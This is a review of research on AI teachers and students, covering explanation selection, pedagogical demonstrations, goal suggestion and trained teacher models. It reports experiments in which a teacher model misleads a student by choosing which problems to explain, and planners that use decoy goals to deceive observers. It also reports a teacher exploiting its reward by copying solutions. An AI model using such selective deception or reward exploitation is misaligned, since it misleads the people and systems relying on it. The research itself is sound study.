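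These findings are strong evidence against the idea that teaching is a Western invention. They do not settle whether it is an instinct, because Brandl and colleagues agree that teaching exists in every society. The variation between societies somewhat supports their account, but an instinct could also develop differently in different surroundings. Raising children who never see anyone teach would settle the question, but it would be unethical.

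Some useful teaching requires very little knowledge of the learner. Adult meerkats give pups dead scorpions at first, then live ones with the sting removed, and finally intact ones. They choose which kind to bring based on the sound of the pups' calls, which indicates age. Age was also a strong predictor of how much teaching the BaYaka adolescents received, but the number of animals they had speared was not. Language models make it easier to test how much a teacher gains from knowing more about its student, because an experimenter can run the same student with and without each lesson.

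### The rule in language models

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, gave a teacher model a set of problems that a student model had to answer. The teacher could explain only a fixed share of them. Citing the toy experiment as a similar idea, they had the teacher rank the problems by expected utility:

> utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

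Suppose the teacher can explain two of these four problems:

| Problem | Chance without explanation | Chance with explanation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With no help, the student gets 1.8 answers right on average. Explaining the two hardest problems, A and C, adds 0.4. Explaining B and C, which have the highest utility, adds 0.7. Explaining B and D, the problems the student is most likely to get right after an explanation, adds 0.45, which is not much better than explaining the hardest. Explaining A or D adds little because A is still too hard afterward and D was already easy. Similarly, Liu and Wu note that their teacher's profile of the student cannot help a student too weak to carry out the procedures and adds little for one that already succeeds nearly every time.

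The teacher has to estimate these probabilities. Saha and colleagues gave it a few examples of the student's answers, some with the student's own explanation and some with the teacher's. The teacher used these examples to imitate the student on each new problem, once with each kind of explanation. The probability it gave to the correct answer was its estimate of the student's chance of answering correctly.

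The problems came from three collections. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require unstated steps, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8k has school mathematics problems. The explanations for the first two gave relevant facts without stating the answer. For GSM8k the teacher gave only the first step of the solution, since the full working would contain the answer. The models came from the Flan-T5 and LLaMA families and had between 780 million and 65 billion weights. The budget ranged from 0% to 100% of the problems, in steps of 20%.

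Saha and colleagues first checked whether explanations helped when the teacher chose problems at random. On StrategyQA, the small Flan-T5-Large answered 58.51% of questions correctly by itself, 62.96% when the larger Flan-T5-XL explained every question, and 81.95% when people wrote the explanations. LLaMA-7B improved from 61.13% to 69.43% with LLaMA-65B as its teacher. LLaMA-7B solved few of the mathematics problems, improving only from 9.62% to 12.25% with hints from LLaMA-13B.

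Choosing which problems to explain made a much larger difference. The table shows Flan-T5-Large's percentage accuracy on StrategyQA when Flan-T5-XL explained 20%, 40% or 60% of the questions.

| Which problems the teacher explained | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.40 | 61.13 | 60.98 |
| Those where the teacher was most confident | 58.66 | 60.11 | 57.35 |
| Those the student seemed least likely to get right alone | 64.19 | 66.66 | 66.81 |
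| Those the student seemed most likely to get right with help | 64.77 | 68.26 | 69.71 |
| Highest estimated utility | 67.83 | 71.32 | 71.17 |
| Highest true utility | 76.56 | 80.78 | 81.51 |

At the 20% budget, ten random explanations produced about one extra correct answer. Ten explanations chosen by estimated utility produced nearly five, and ten chosen by true utility produced nine. To calculate true utility, the teacher needs the student's actual probabilities with and without the explanation, so it is more a ceiling than a practical method. The difference between the last two results, about four correct answers, is how much a better model of the student could add.

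The student did worse when the teacher explained every question than when it explained a well-chosen fifth of them, because some of the teacher's explanations replaced good reasoning by the student with worse reasoning. Selection helped less on CommonsenseQA, which is easier. Accuracy there peaked at 91.30% when the teacher explained four fifths of the questions, chosen by utility, compared with 89.72% when it explained all of them.

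### How much the answer key helps

In these results the teacher had the correct answers when it calculated utility, which let it avoid explaining problems where its explanation would mislead the student. When the teacher, Flan-T5-XL, had to treat its own answers as correct, most of the advantage disappeared. The student scored 62.29% at the 20% budget and 62.44% at the 60% budget. It scored 65.06% at the 60% budget when the teacher instead explained the problems on which the student was least confident.

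A stronger teacher depended less on having the correct answers. With LLaMA-65B teaching LLaMA-7B at the 20% budget, the student scored 66.22% when the teacher relied on its own answers and 66.52% when it had the correct ones. Choosing problems at random gave 62.29%. At the 40% budget the correct answers made more difference, with the student scoring 67.39% without them and 70.16% with them.

A weaker model can teach a stronger one if it explains only the problems where its explanation is better than the student's own. Flan-T5-XL scored 68.12% alone. When the smaller Flan-T5-Large explained randomly chosen problems, the score fell steadily as it explained more of them, reaching 61.86% when it explained them all. When the smaller model chose problems by utility, the score rose to 70.88% at the 20% budget and 72.63% at 60%. But here too, the teacher had the correct answers to guide its choices,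 which a weaker model would often lack in practice.

### Adapting the explanation, and what carries over

The teacher can also use its knowledge of the student to decide how to explain. Saha and colleagues showed their teacher human explanations that had turned this student's wrong answers into right ones, and had it write similar explanations. At the 20% budget, this raised Flan-T5-Large's score from 67.83% to 69.28%. With the larger LLaMA pair, the gain was 2.4 points but not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Other researchers have used models of the learner to choose demonstrations.

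The adapted explanations tended to be shorter and more direct. One question was whether a computer can be programmed entirely in Boolean algebra. The student answered "no" after a general explanation that defined Boolean algebra and computer programs, and "yes" after a shorter one that mentioned that Boolean algebra is used in computer programming. The shorter explanation suits a weak reader, but it also comes closer to giving away the answer, so the small gain may not reflect better teaching.

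A different experiment tested whether explanations helped with later problems that the teacher had not explained. In each of five rounds, LLaMA-65B chose and explained two problems, which were added with their explanations to LLaMA-7B's prompt. LLaMA-7B then answered new questions alone. Its accuracy rose from 55.74% after the first round to 61.57% after the fifth. With the same number of worked questions but no explanations, its accuracy rose from 55.45% to 57.93%. With explanations written by LLaMA-7B itself, it fell from 56.08% to 53.85%.

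The teacher passed this transfer test by a modest margin. Scores varied by several points between runs in most rounds, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The student was also frozen, so the benefit was temporary.

### Choosing problems in order to mislead

A teacher can also use its estimates of utility to find the problems where its help would do the most harm. Saha and colleagues reversed the ranking so that Flan-T5-XL explained the lowest-utility problems first. The student, Flan-T5-Large, would probably have answered these correctly alone but would get them wrong after the explanation. Its accuracy fell from 58.51% to 52.98% at the 20% budget and to 50.80% at 60%, which is about chance on yes-or-no questions.

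In this experiment, the damage came entirely from the choice of which problems to explain. The teacher gave its ordinary explanations and had not been told to write anything false. When it explained every problem, the student did slightly better than it would have alone.

In a second experiment, Saha and colleagues prompted the teacher with false explanations, such as one stating that strawberries grow high up on trees, so that it would write misleading ones. This did much less harm, lowering accuracy by between 0.2 and 3.2 points, depending on the budget, compared with ordinary explanations of the same problems. The student still did better than it would have with no teacher. Checking an AI teacher's explanations for deliberate falsehoods could therefore miss the more damaging strategy. A better check is to compare the student's results with and without the teacher.

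*Controlling the message* (Rhodes, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2015) found that preschoolers asked to teach a concept chose information that covered it well, but those asked to deceive sometimes chose information that supported the false message.

### Can newer models predict what students find hard?

Saha and colleagues' models are now old. Today's models would solve most of these problems easily, but they may still be bad at judging what someone else will find difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions in medicine, English reading and writing, and mathematics. They compared the ratings with difficulty levels based on real students' results. More than 300 students had attempted each medical question.

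The models' difficulty rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the correct order, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44, so greater problem-solving ability did not bring better judgement of difficulty. The more advanced models generally overestimated students, and the models' ratings were closer to one another than to the students' results. Asking GPT-5 to imagine weak, average and strong students, then averaging its ratings, raised its correlation to 0.47.

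These models rated questions for students in general, without seeing any student's work. Saha and colleagues' teacher had the considerable advantage of seeing a few examples of its particular student's answers. But a teacher has to be able to read student work to benefit from it, and *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) found that 11 models that process both images and text did worse on students' mathematics work when it contained errors. Much of the gap came from questions that only required describing what was on the page. The models therefore had trouble with the work of the students who most needed help, even before trying to diagnose a mistake.

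This may be partly because models learn mostly from polished, correct writing. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared models imitating novices with real novices thinking aloud, and described the models as too coherent, wordy and confident. Training on mistakes seems to help. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generated artificial errors and kept those where the misconception matched the wrong answer. Models trained on these errors became better at predicting the wrong answer a misconception would produce, and at working out the misconception behind a wrong answer.

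### Helping too often

Deciding when to intervene also tests whether a teacher knows what its student can do. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed four teacher models a student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each addition, the teacher could wait or use its only chance to intervene. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, worked on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers, and solved 43% of them without help.

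The teachers stepped in on 90% of the problems, after seeing only 18% of the reasoning on average. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems the student would have solved anyway. About a quarter of the interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one. Telling the teachers to step in only if truly necessary made little difference.

When Teo and colleagues showed the teachers the complete reasoning and told them whether the final answer was right, the intervention rate fell to 54%. The teachers then left the student alone in more than 97% of the cases where its answer was right. This suggests that they could hold back but couldn't tell from the early reasoning when they should. They may also have stepped in early because doing so carried no penalty.

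On 30 brain teasers, people stepped in less often than the models (74% of the time compared with 94%) and later, after seeing 74% of the reasoning instead of 24%. They also revealed the full solution less often, in 5.4% of their messages compared with 14.2%. Even when people knew that the student was right, they commented about 40% of the time, sometimes to praise the answer and sometimes to point out a flawed step.

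The models' help did not carry over to new problems. Teo and colleagues gave the student a related problem along with the record of the earlier one, including the teacher's message. The student scored 2 points lower in mathematics, 4 points lower in debugging and 4 points higher in brain teasers than when it attempted the new problem from scratch, and the gain in brain teasers was not significant. The older LLaMA teacher did better on its transfer test, but it had chosen ten problems to explain, while these teachers commented once on a single problem.

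In *DICE*, Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026) used the utility rule to teach a mathematics tutor when not to help. At each point in a conversation, they simulated the student's next response after each kind of help and after no help. Another model scored the student's progress as 1, 0.5 or 0. They calculated the value of helping as the average score with help minus the average score without it, applying Saha and colleagues' subtraction to a single turn.

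By this measure, nearly half of the interventions recommended in the training data had no benefit or did harm. According to Pal and colleagues, this happens because the people or models who write the recommendations can usually see the correct solution, which makes intervening look justified more often than it is. The researchers' own tutor learned from each recommended intervention in proportion to its measured value and ignored those that did not help.

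They tested the tutor on sets of three related problems, from easy to hard, with 20 turns for the whole set. The simulated student solved all three in 56.4% of sessions, compared with 44.0% for the best of the earlier tutors. The tutor interrupted students who were already right at a rate of 2.8%, compared with between 42% and 90% for the others. Some of its reliability came from separate checks on the student's answers. Without one of these checks, it accepted incorrect final answers at a rate of 29.1%. Because the tutor was present for all three problems, these results show that it helped more efficiently, but they don't show whether the student could do more alone.

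## Demonstrations that make the goal clear

Saha and colleagues' student was always given the question it had to answer. An agent that can pursue many goals may be unable to tell which one a teacher is demonstrating, because one demonstration often fits several. It may copy the teacher's actions and still miss the goal. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, call this problem goal ambiguity. In their example, a green and a red block lie close together on a table, with a blue block further away. If a teacher demonstrates "blue close to green" by moving blue over to green, blue also ends up close to red, so the student can't tell which of the two mattered. If the teacher moves green over to blue instead, away from red, the goal is clear.

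### Working out the goal

A student can infer the goal of a demonstration with Bayes' rule:

> P(g | d) = P(d | g) × P(g) / Σ P(d | g′) × P(g′)

P(g) is the probability the student assigned to goal g before seeing demonstration d, and the sum runs over all possible goals g′. P(d | g) is the probability that an agent pursuing g would produce d. If the same action always has the same effect, the student can calculate P(d | g) by multiplying the probabilities of the individual actions.

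Suppose the student thinks at first that "blue close to green" and "blue close to red" are equally likely. The shortest demonstration moves blue up to the pair. A robot aiming for either goal would do this 70% of the time, so the probability of "blue close to green" is 0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5), which is still 50%. Moving green to blue takes slightly longer, so a robot aiming for "blue close to green" does it only 20% of the time. A robot aiming for "blue close to red" does it 1% of the time, by mistake. After this demonstration, the probability of "blue close to green" is 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5), or about 95%.

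The clearer demonstration is therefore the one that the robot would choose less often if it were only doing the task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016, turn this into a rule for teachers:

> P(teacher shows d | g) is proportional to P(g | d)^α

The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours clear demonstrations. If the two block demonstrations were the only options, a robot just doing the task would choose the clearer one 22% of the time. A teacher would choose it 66% of the time with α = 1 and 96% with α = 5.

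People seem to teach in roughly this way. Ho and colleagues had participants move through a grid with three possible goals, where some routes ruled out the other goals sooner. Participants who had to show the goal to a partner took these routes 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task. In a second experiment, each of three tile colours could be safe or lose them points. Participants showing the task often doubled back over safe tiles, averaging 1.38 revisits compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards from behaviour learned more accurately from the paths of participants who were showing the task, even though it assumes that a demonstrator is only doing the task. Clear demonstrations can therefore help a student that isn't designed to recognise teaching.

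Roboticists call a movement legible if an observer can quickly work out its goal. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes a framework that rewards an agent for the legibility of each action. The same calculation can also be used to deceive an observer. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), a planner can make an agent head towards a decoy goal first and turn to the real one later.

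### A teacher rewarded for clear demonstrations

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a teacher to find clear demonstrations. Their main test uses three blocks and two simulated robot arms, one for the teacher and one for the student. A goal specifies which blocks should be close together and which should be on top of which. The 35 possible goals include stacks and pyramids.

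The teacher first learns to reach all the goals. Each time it succeeds, it uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from its own movements, as though another robot had made them. If it infers the goal it was actually pursuing, it gets an extra reward of 1. The researchers call this a pedagogical teacher and compare it with a naive teacher, trained without the extra reward. The pedagogical teacher could identify the goal of 95.6% of its own demonstrations, compared with 83.4% for the naive teacher. From starting positions chosen to be ambiguous, the naive teacher's demonstrations for two different goals achieved the same result 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher.

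The student then learns from demonstrations and from its own practice. After each demonstration, it infers the goal from what it would have been aiming for if it had made the same movements itself. The teacher signals whether the inference is right. If it is, the student keeps the demonstration to train on. Either way, the student then tries to reach the goal it inferred.

This method works poorly if the student moves in much the same way for different goals. A pragmatic student therefore gets an extra reward, like the pedagogical teacher's, for reaching a goal in a way that lets it identify that goal afterwards. A literal student gets no such reward. The table shows how often the student in each pairing correctly inferred the teacher's goal, and how often it could reach a goal, with 100 or 1,000 demonstrations per goal.

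| Teacher and student | Inferred, 100 | Reached, 100 | Inferred, 1,000 | Reached, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

With few demonstrations, the student's practice mattered more than the teacher's clarity, raising correct inferences by about 30 points by itself, compared with about 19 for the pedagogical teacher. With 1,000 demonstrations, the teacher mattered more, adding nearly five points while practice by itself added less than one. This is probably because a well-trained student can already tell most goals apart and struggles only with ambiguous demonstrations. By then every student could reach nearly all the goals. Clear demonstrations are therefore most useful when demonstrations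 are scarce, although with only 10 per goal no pairing mastered every goal.

In one comparison, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave the student from the best pairing an additional training signal to match the teacher's actions. The student still reached 52.5% of the goals but inferred only 2.3% of them correctly, because copying distorted the action probabilities it used to infer goals.

The researchers also tried a much simpler game, in which an agent draws two balls from a bucket. Drawing orange then pink achieves both goals, while pink then orange achieves only the first. To demonstrate the first goal, the naive teacher used both sequences, but the pedagogical teacher always drew pink then orange. The clearer demonstration took no longer, since every demonstration is two draws. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré,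 Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) had earlier used the same game, but gave the student a hand-written rule instead of practice. Purple balls were the most common, and if five demonstrations in a row looked too unusual to be chance draws, the student concluded that purple balls were useless.

The pedagogical teacher's reward depends on whether it can infer the goal from its own demonstrations, which is only a proxy for whether a student can. A student has a different, half-trained policy and may interpret the same demonstrations differently. With 100 demonstrations per goal, even the pragmatic student inferred the goal correctly from only 69.2% of them, compared with 95.6% for the teacher. The teacher finishes training before any student is involved and has no model of one.

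The teaching policy determines only how to demonstrate a goal. The designers defined the 35 goals, and a fixed procedure picks one at random for each demonstration from those the student has already reached.

### Suggesting goals just out of reach

In *Help Me Explore*, Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) studied the opposite case, a teacher that chooses goals but never demonstrates anything. The student is GANGSTR, the agent on which Caselles-Dupré and colleagues based their robots. GANGSTR is autotelic, meaning it sets its own goals, and in this study it has to master about 70,000 possible arrangements of five blocks.

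GANGSTR keeps a map of the arrangements of blocks it has come across and of how reliably it can get from one to another. To reach a difficult arrangement, it plans a route through easier ones. It estimates its chance of success by multiplying the success rates along the route, so two steps that each work 90% of the time give 81%. But it can only choose goals it has already come across, so if its own movements never produce a tower of four blocks, it never practises building one.

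The teacher steps in during a small share of episodes. Suppose GANGSTR can build a tower of three but has never seen a tower of four. The teacher first proposes the tower of three. If GANGSTR succeeds, the teacher proposes the tower of four, which is one block move away. If GANGSTR then fails, it stores the pair of goals and can rehearse both later by itself.

Akakzia and colleagues tested the agent on 11 classes of arrangement. Without a teacher, it never discovered towers of four or five. It discovered some others, such as two separate towers of two, but couldn't build them reliably until the teacher began to propose them. Teaching in 0.2% of episodes was enough for the agent to master all 11 classes. With teaching in 20% of episodes, it learned much faster, and about 30% of the way through training the teacher ran out of new goals to propose. The agent learned more slowly when taught in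 every episode than when taught in 5% or 20% of them.

Agents that were rarely taught needed to rehearse the goals they had failed at. Without rehearsal, an agent taught in 0.2% of episodes struggled, while one taught in 20% still succeeded, but more slowly.

An agent that chooses well among its own goals may still need a teacher. Akakzia and colleagues tested an agent that practised the classes of goal on which it was improving fastest. It did better than an agent that chose at random, but still did not master some classes. Another version, which favoured goals it was uncertain about, did no better than random choice. Neither version could choose an arrangement it had not yet found.

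The teacher in these experiments follows a script. It has a complete map of the possible arrangements, supplied by the designers, and an exact record of which ones the student has found, so it never has to estimate what the student can do. The student sets most of its own goals and the teacher adds intermediate ones, but the designers chose the final goal of mastering all the arrangements. The results are good evidence that a few well-chosen suggestions can change what an agent learns, but they don't show that a teacher could learn to make those suggestions.

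### Working out what the student wants and sees

A teacher that isn't told a student's goal or field of view has to infer them from the student's behaviour. In *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023) built teachers that do this in a grid with keys and doors of four colours. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others know, want and perceive. The researchers assign each student a door to open and a field of view of 3 by 3 cells, 5 by 5 cells or the whole grid.

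The teacher knows neither. It watches the student in a small grid and applies Bayes' rule to every combination of door and field of view. If the student walks past the yellow key, for example, it may not want that key or it may not have seen it. The teacher then picks a demonstration for a larger grid of nine rooms, where a longer demonstration can reveal more keys and doors. It chooses the one with the highest expected value of

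> utility = student's reward after the demonstration − cost of the demonstration

This is similar to Saha and colleagues' expected-utility rule, but it subtracts a penalty for the teacher's effort. A student that opens its door in 100 of the 544 allowed steps earns a reward of about 0.83. If the demonstration was half as long as the longest one available, the penalty is 0.30, which leaves a utility of 0.53.

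The table shows the average utility when the teacher had watched the student for a full episode or for only ten moves. The narrow view is 3 by 3 cells.

| Teacher | Narrow view, full episode | Narrow view, ten moves | Whole grid visible, full episode | Whole grid visible, ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the student's goal, view and behaviour | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Infers goal and view, correct model of behaviour | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
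| Infers goal and view, approximate model | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Same for all, best average utility | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Same for all, shows every key and door | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

A good model helped most when the student saw little and so needed specific help. But after only ten moves, the teacher with the approximate model did worse than one that gave every student the demonstration with the best average utility. The approximate model assumes that a student looking for something wanders at random, but the real students search systematically. Over a full episode, the teacher could largely recover from this mistake because it knows the goal for certain once the student picks up a key.

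In another experiment, students had to find the three musical buttons on a toy with 20 buttons. Some students expected exactly three musical buttons, so seeing those three was enough. Others had no expectations and needed to see all 20. Sometimes the two kinds of student behaved identically, and the teacher then showed only the three musical buttons, so the second kind didn't get the information it needed. Penalizing longer demonstrations pushes a teacher that is unsure about its student towards showing too little.

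In this work the teacher has to discover the student's goal, while in Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' experiments the student has to discover the teacher's. Neither the students nor the teacher is trained. The students follow a hand-written decision procedure, and the teacher chooses from ready-made demonstrations. Grislain and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to train a teacher that produces its own demonstrations.

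### Students that choose their teacher

A student can also make some of the teacher's decisions. *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018; first published in 2012) describes a simulated arm that learns to throw a ball and to place it at a given angle. In each episode, the arm chooses what to practise, whether to practise alone or ask for help, and which of three teachers to ask. It mostly makes the choices that have recently brought it the most progress, with asking for help carrying twice the penalty of practising alone.

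The student can mimic the teacher's movement, or it can emulate the teacher by aiming for the same result with its own movements. Of the three teachers, the first was an expert at throwing and the other two at placing. The student misread the third teacher's movements, taking two of the 14 numbers that describe a movement as their opposites. It learned to mimic this teacher only rarely, but it emulated this teacher as often as it emulated the second. A student that recognises the result can therefore still learn from a teacher whose movements it can't copy.

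The student made smaller errors than versions that always practised alone, always mimicked or always emulated, and it relied less on the teachers as it improved. It chose its own goals within the two skills the designers had selected. The teachers were only sets of stored demonstrations.

A student's rule for choosing among teachers can produce odd results. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, a student with five teachers picked the same one 93% of the time, even though that teacher had the smallest reward for reaching the goal. The paper interprets this as a preference for safety and consistency, partly because that teacher's penalty for each step was small. But another teacher had an even smaller penalty and twice the reward. The student chooses teachers based on their past rewards, so one that got ahead early could stay ahead. This may explain the result better than a preference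 for caution.

### Teachers that are themselves trained

More recent systems train the teacher for a particular student. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where the teacher sees more than the student. In its maze experiment, the teacher can tell a safe path from lava but the student can't, so a teacher trained only to reach the exit takes a shortcut that the student can't follow. The method therefore subtracts from the teacher's reward a measure of how much its choice of action differs from the student's. The teacher then takes a longer route that the student can easily copy. The same method taught a simulated drone to keep its camera pointing forward, so that a student relying on the camera could see obstacles. Unlike the pedagogical teacher, this teacher adapts to its student during training, but the designers still set the task.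 *RAIL* (2026) also aims to train teachers that suit students with different observations.

For language models, *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) trains a teacher to continue a student's unfinished reasoning instead of starting the problem again. The teacher earns a reward when the continuation reaches the correct answer, so it learns to build on the student's partial reasoning. However, the reward doesn't depend on whether the student learns anything.

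*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) gives a grounded reward to a teacher that creates practice environments. The reward is the student's total improvement across a set of test environments, minus a penalty for uneven improvement. For example, gains of 4, 4 and 4 points have the same total as gains of 12, 0 and 0, but the second set is penalized because its measure of unevenness is about 1.7 rather than 0. The teacher chooses only the intermediate goals, since the designers choose the tests that define success.

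Other recent teachers also choose intermediate goals, with less training or none. In *TEACH* (2025), a teacher proposes goals from a given set, using the student's estimates of how well it will do. The simulated teachers in *AgentSchool* (2026) pick tasks of suitable difficulty, keep notes on which kinds of help worked, and adjust their later plans based on those notes. *MAGELLAN* (2025) has no teacher. Its student, a language model, predicts how much progress it would make on each goal, including goals similar to ones it has practised, and uses these predictions to choose its goals.

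## A teacher trained to explain known solutions

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' pedagogical teacher started with the goal and only had to make it clear. A language model is in a similar position when it has the solution to a problem and has to write the reasoning that leads there. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes a small model trained to write this reasoning, called a Reinforcement-Learned Teacher (RLT).

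Engineers usually distill reasoning from models trained to solve problems. A solver is rewarded for correct answers, so it learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and in practice this training mostly improves large models that are already capable. The reward also doesn't measure whether anyone could learn from the solver's reasoning. An RLT instead receives both the problem and its solution and writes an explanation connecting them, which is easier than solving the problem. Some other teachers invent their own problems, but an RLT's problems come from an existing collection, so it decides only how to explain the solutions.

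### A reward in two parts

To score an explanation, the training algorithm places it between the question and the solution and feeds the whole text to a student model. The student gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it, but doesn't write any text itself. The algorithm calculates the reward from these probabilities.

The first part measures how likely the student finds the solution after reading the explanation:

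> r₁ = avg log P(s | q, t) + α × min log P(s | q, t)

Here q is the question, t is the explanation, s is the solution, and P is the probability the student gives each token of the solution. If a solution has two tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average log probability is about −0.40. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the average is about −1.20, which is worse.

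The second part measures how implausible the student finds the explanation itself:

> r₂ = avg KL(T ‖ S) + α × max KL(T ‖ S)

T stands for the teacher's probabilities for the next token of the explanation, and S for the student's. The teacher has seen the solution, while the student has seen only the question and the explanation so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. Suppose the next token is the answer, "12", and the teacher gives it a probability of 90%. At the start of the explanation, the student might give it 10%, and the divergence is about 1.76 if we treat all other tokens as one alternative. After the explanation has worked through the calculation, the student might give it 80%, and the divergence falls to about 0.04.

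The full reward is r₁ − λ × r₂, with λ = 3 and α = 0.01. In a long text, an average could hide a single step that the student cannot follow, and the minimum and maximum terms prevent this.

With the first part alone, the teacher's best move is to repeat the solution. Language models tend to repeat text they have just seen, so a student that reads the solution in the explanation will predict it again with near certainty. When Cetin and colleagues removed the second part, the penalty, the teacher began copying solutions. One problem asked for a program that calculates how many sheets of paper a document needs when printed on both sides. The teacher trained with both parts tried several page counts and worked out a formula, but the teacher trained without the penalty copied the finished solution. Students trained on such copies averaged 34.1% on the researchers' tests, down from 39.2% before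 training. LeCTR's advisers failed in a similar way when they earned their reward by choosing the student's moves.

Removing the minimum and maximum terms did less damage. The explanations became almost twice as long as the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning used for comparison and repeated many steps, and the students' average fell from 49.5% to 47.4%.

### How much the students learned

The teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 7 billion weights. It trained on just under 17,000 problems in mathematics and coding, then wrote explanations of the same problems for new students to train on. Other students trained on the same problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, and tidied by another model. The tests were AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), MATH 500 (competition-style problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The table gives percentage scores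 for students with 7 and 32 billion weights.

| Student | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| 7B, R1's reasoning | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| 7B, RLT's explanations | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| 32B, before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 53.2 |
| 32B, R1's reasoning | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 | 71.5 |
| 32B, RLT's explanations | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 | 73.2 |

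The margins over R1 are thin. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference between 23.3% and 20.0% is one problem. For the larger students, the RLT's lead is about six questions out of 728, and each student answered each question only once. The lead was wider when students trained on only 1,000 problems (47.4% against 42.4% for the smaller student, and 71.4% against 65.6% for the larger). On a separate coding test, the smaller student did slightly worse with the RLT than with R1. The safest conclusion is that the RLT roughly matched a teacher almost a hundred times its size.

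In its announcement, Sakana AI reports 26.3% for the smaller student taught by the RLT and 18.9% for the one taught by R1. These figures match the students' relative improvement over the untrained model, so they are not test scores. The company also says training the larger student took less than a day on a single machine, compared with months for ordinary reinforcement learning.

The RLT still relied partly on R1. Before reinforcement learning, it trained briefly on explanations adapted from R1's reasoning, and the student model that scored its explanations had also trained on R1's reasoning. The method also needs known solutions, which in some fields only a stronger model could supply.

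### A starting point for further training

Cetin and colleagues also trained the smaller students with ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The student that started from the RLT's explanations reached an average of 50.5%, the one that started from R1's reasoning reached 48.3%, and one that started from neither reached 40.8%. Compared with R1's student, the RLT's student got about three more AIME problems and six more MATH 500 problems right, but about nine fewer on GPQA. The two therefore answered about the same number of questions correctly, and the RLT's student had a higher average because each AIME problem counts for more.

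A more telling comparison used a teacher the same size as the RLT. The researchers trained the same 7B model as a solver and used its reasoning to prepare a new student. After its own reinforcement learning, the student reached only 38.6%, or 43.9% if GPT-4.1-mini had first cleaned up the solver's reasoning. This suggests that a small model is more useful as an explainer than as a solver, although the RLT also had the solutions and the initial training on R1's reasoning.

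The RLT's skill carried over to countdown, a game it had never trained on. Players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 4 × 6 + 10 to make 34. A student trained on the RLT's explanations of 16,000 solved puzzles beat the 50.8% reached by a student trained with reinforcement learning on the game itself. But the first student saw thousands of solutions, while the second learned only whether its answers were right. Training a student on the same solutions without explanations would have shown how much the explanations added.

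### Does the reward track learning?

The RLT's reward measures how well a student predicts a solution when given the explanation, which may differ from what a student can do after training on the explanation. To check the connection, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher, before its reinforcement learning, write 16 explanations of each problem. They ranked the explanations by reward, put the best one for each problem in one training set, the second best in another and so on, and trained a student on each set. The correlation between the sets' rank and the students' scores was above 0.89.

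That is good evidence for the reward, but only on ordinary explanations. A teacher trained to maximise the reward could find unusual explanations that score well and teach badly, as it did when the reward lacked its second part. The final students' scores suggest that the complete reward mostly avoids this. Even before the teacher had any reinforcement learning, selecting the best-ranked set gave 90% of the improvement that R1's reasoning gave.

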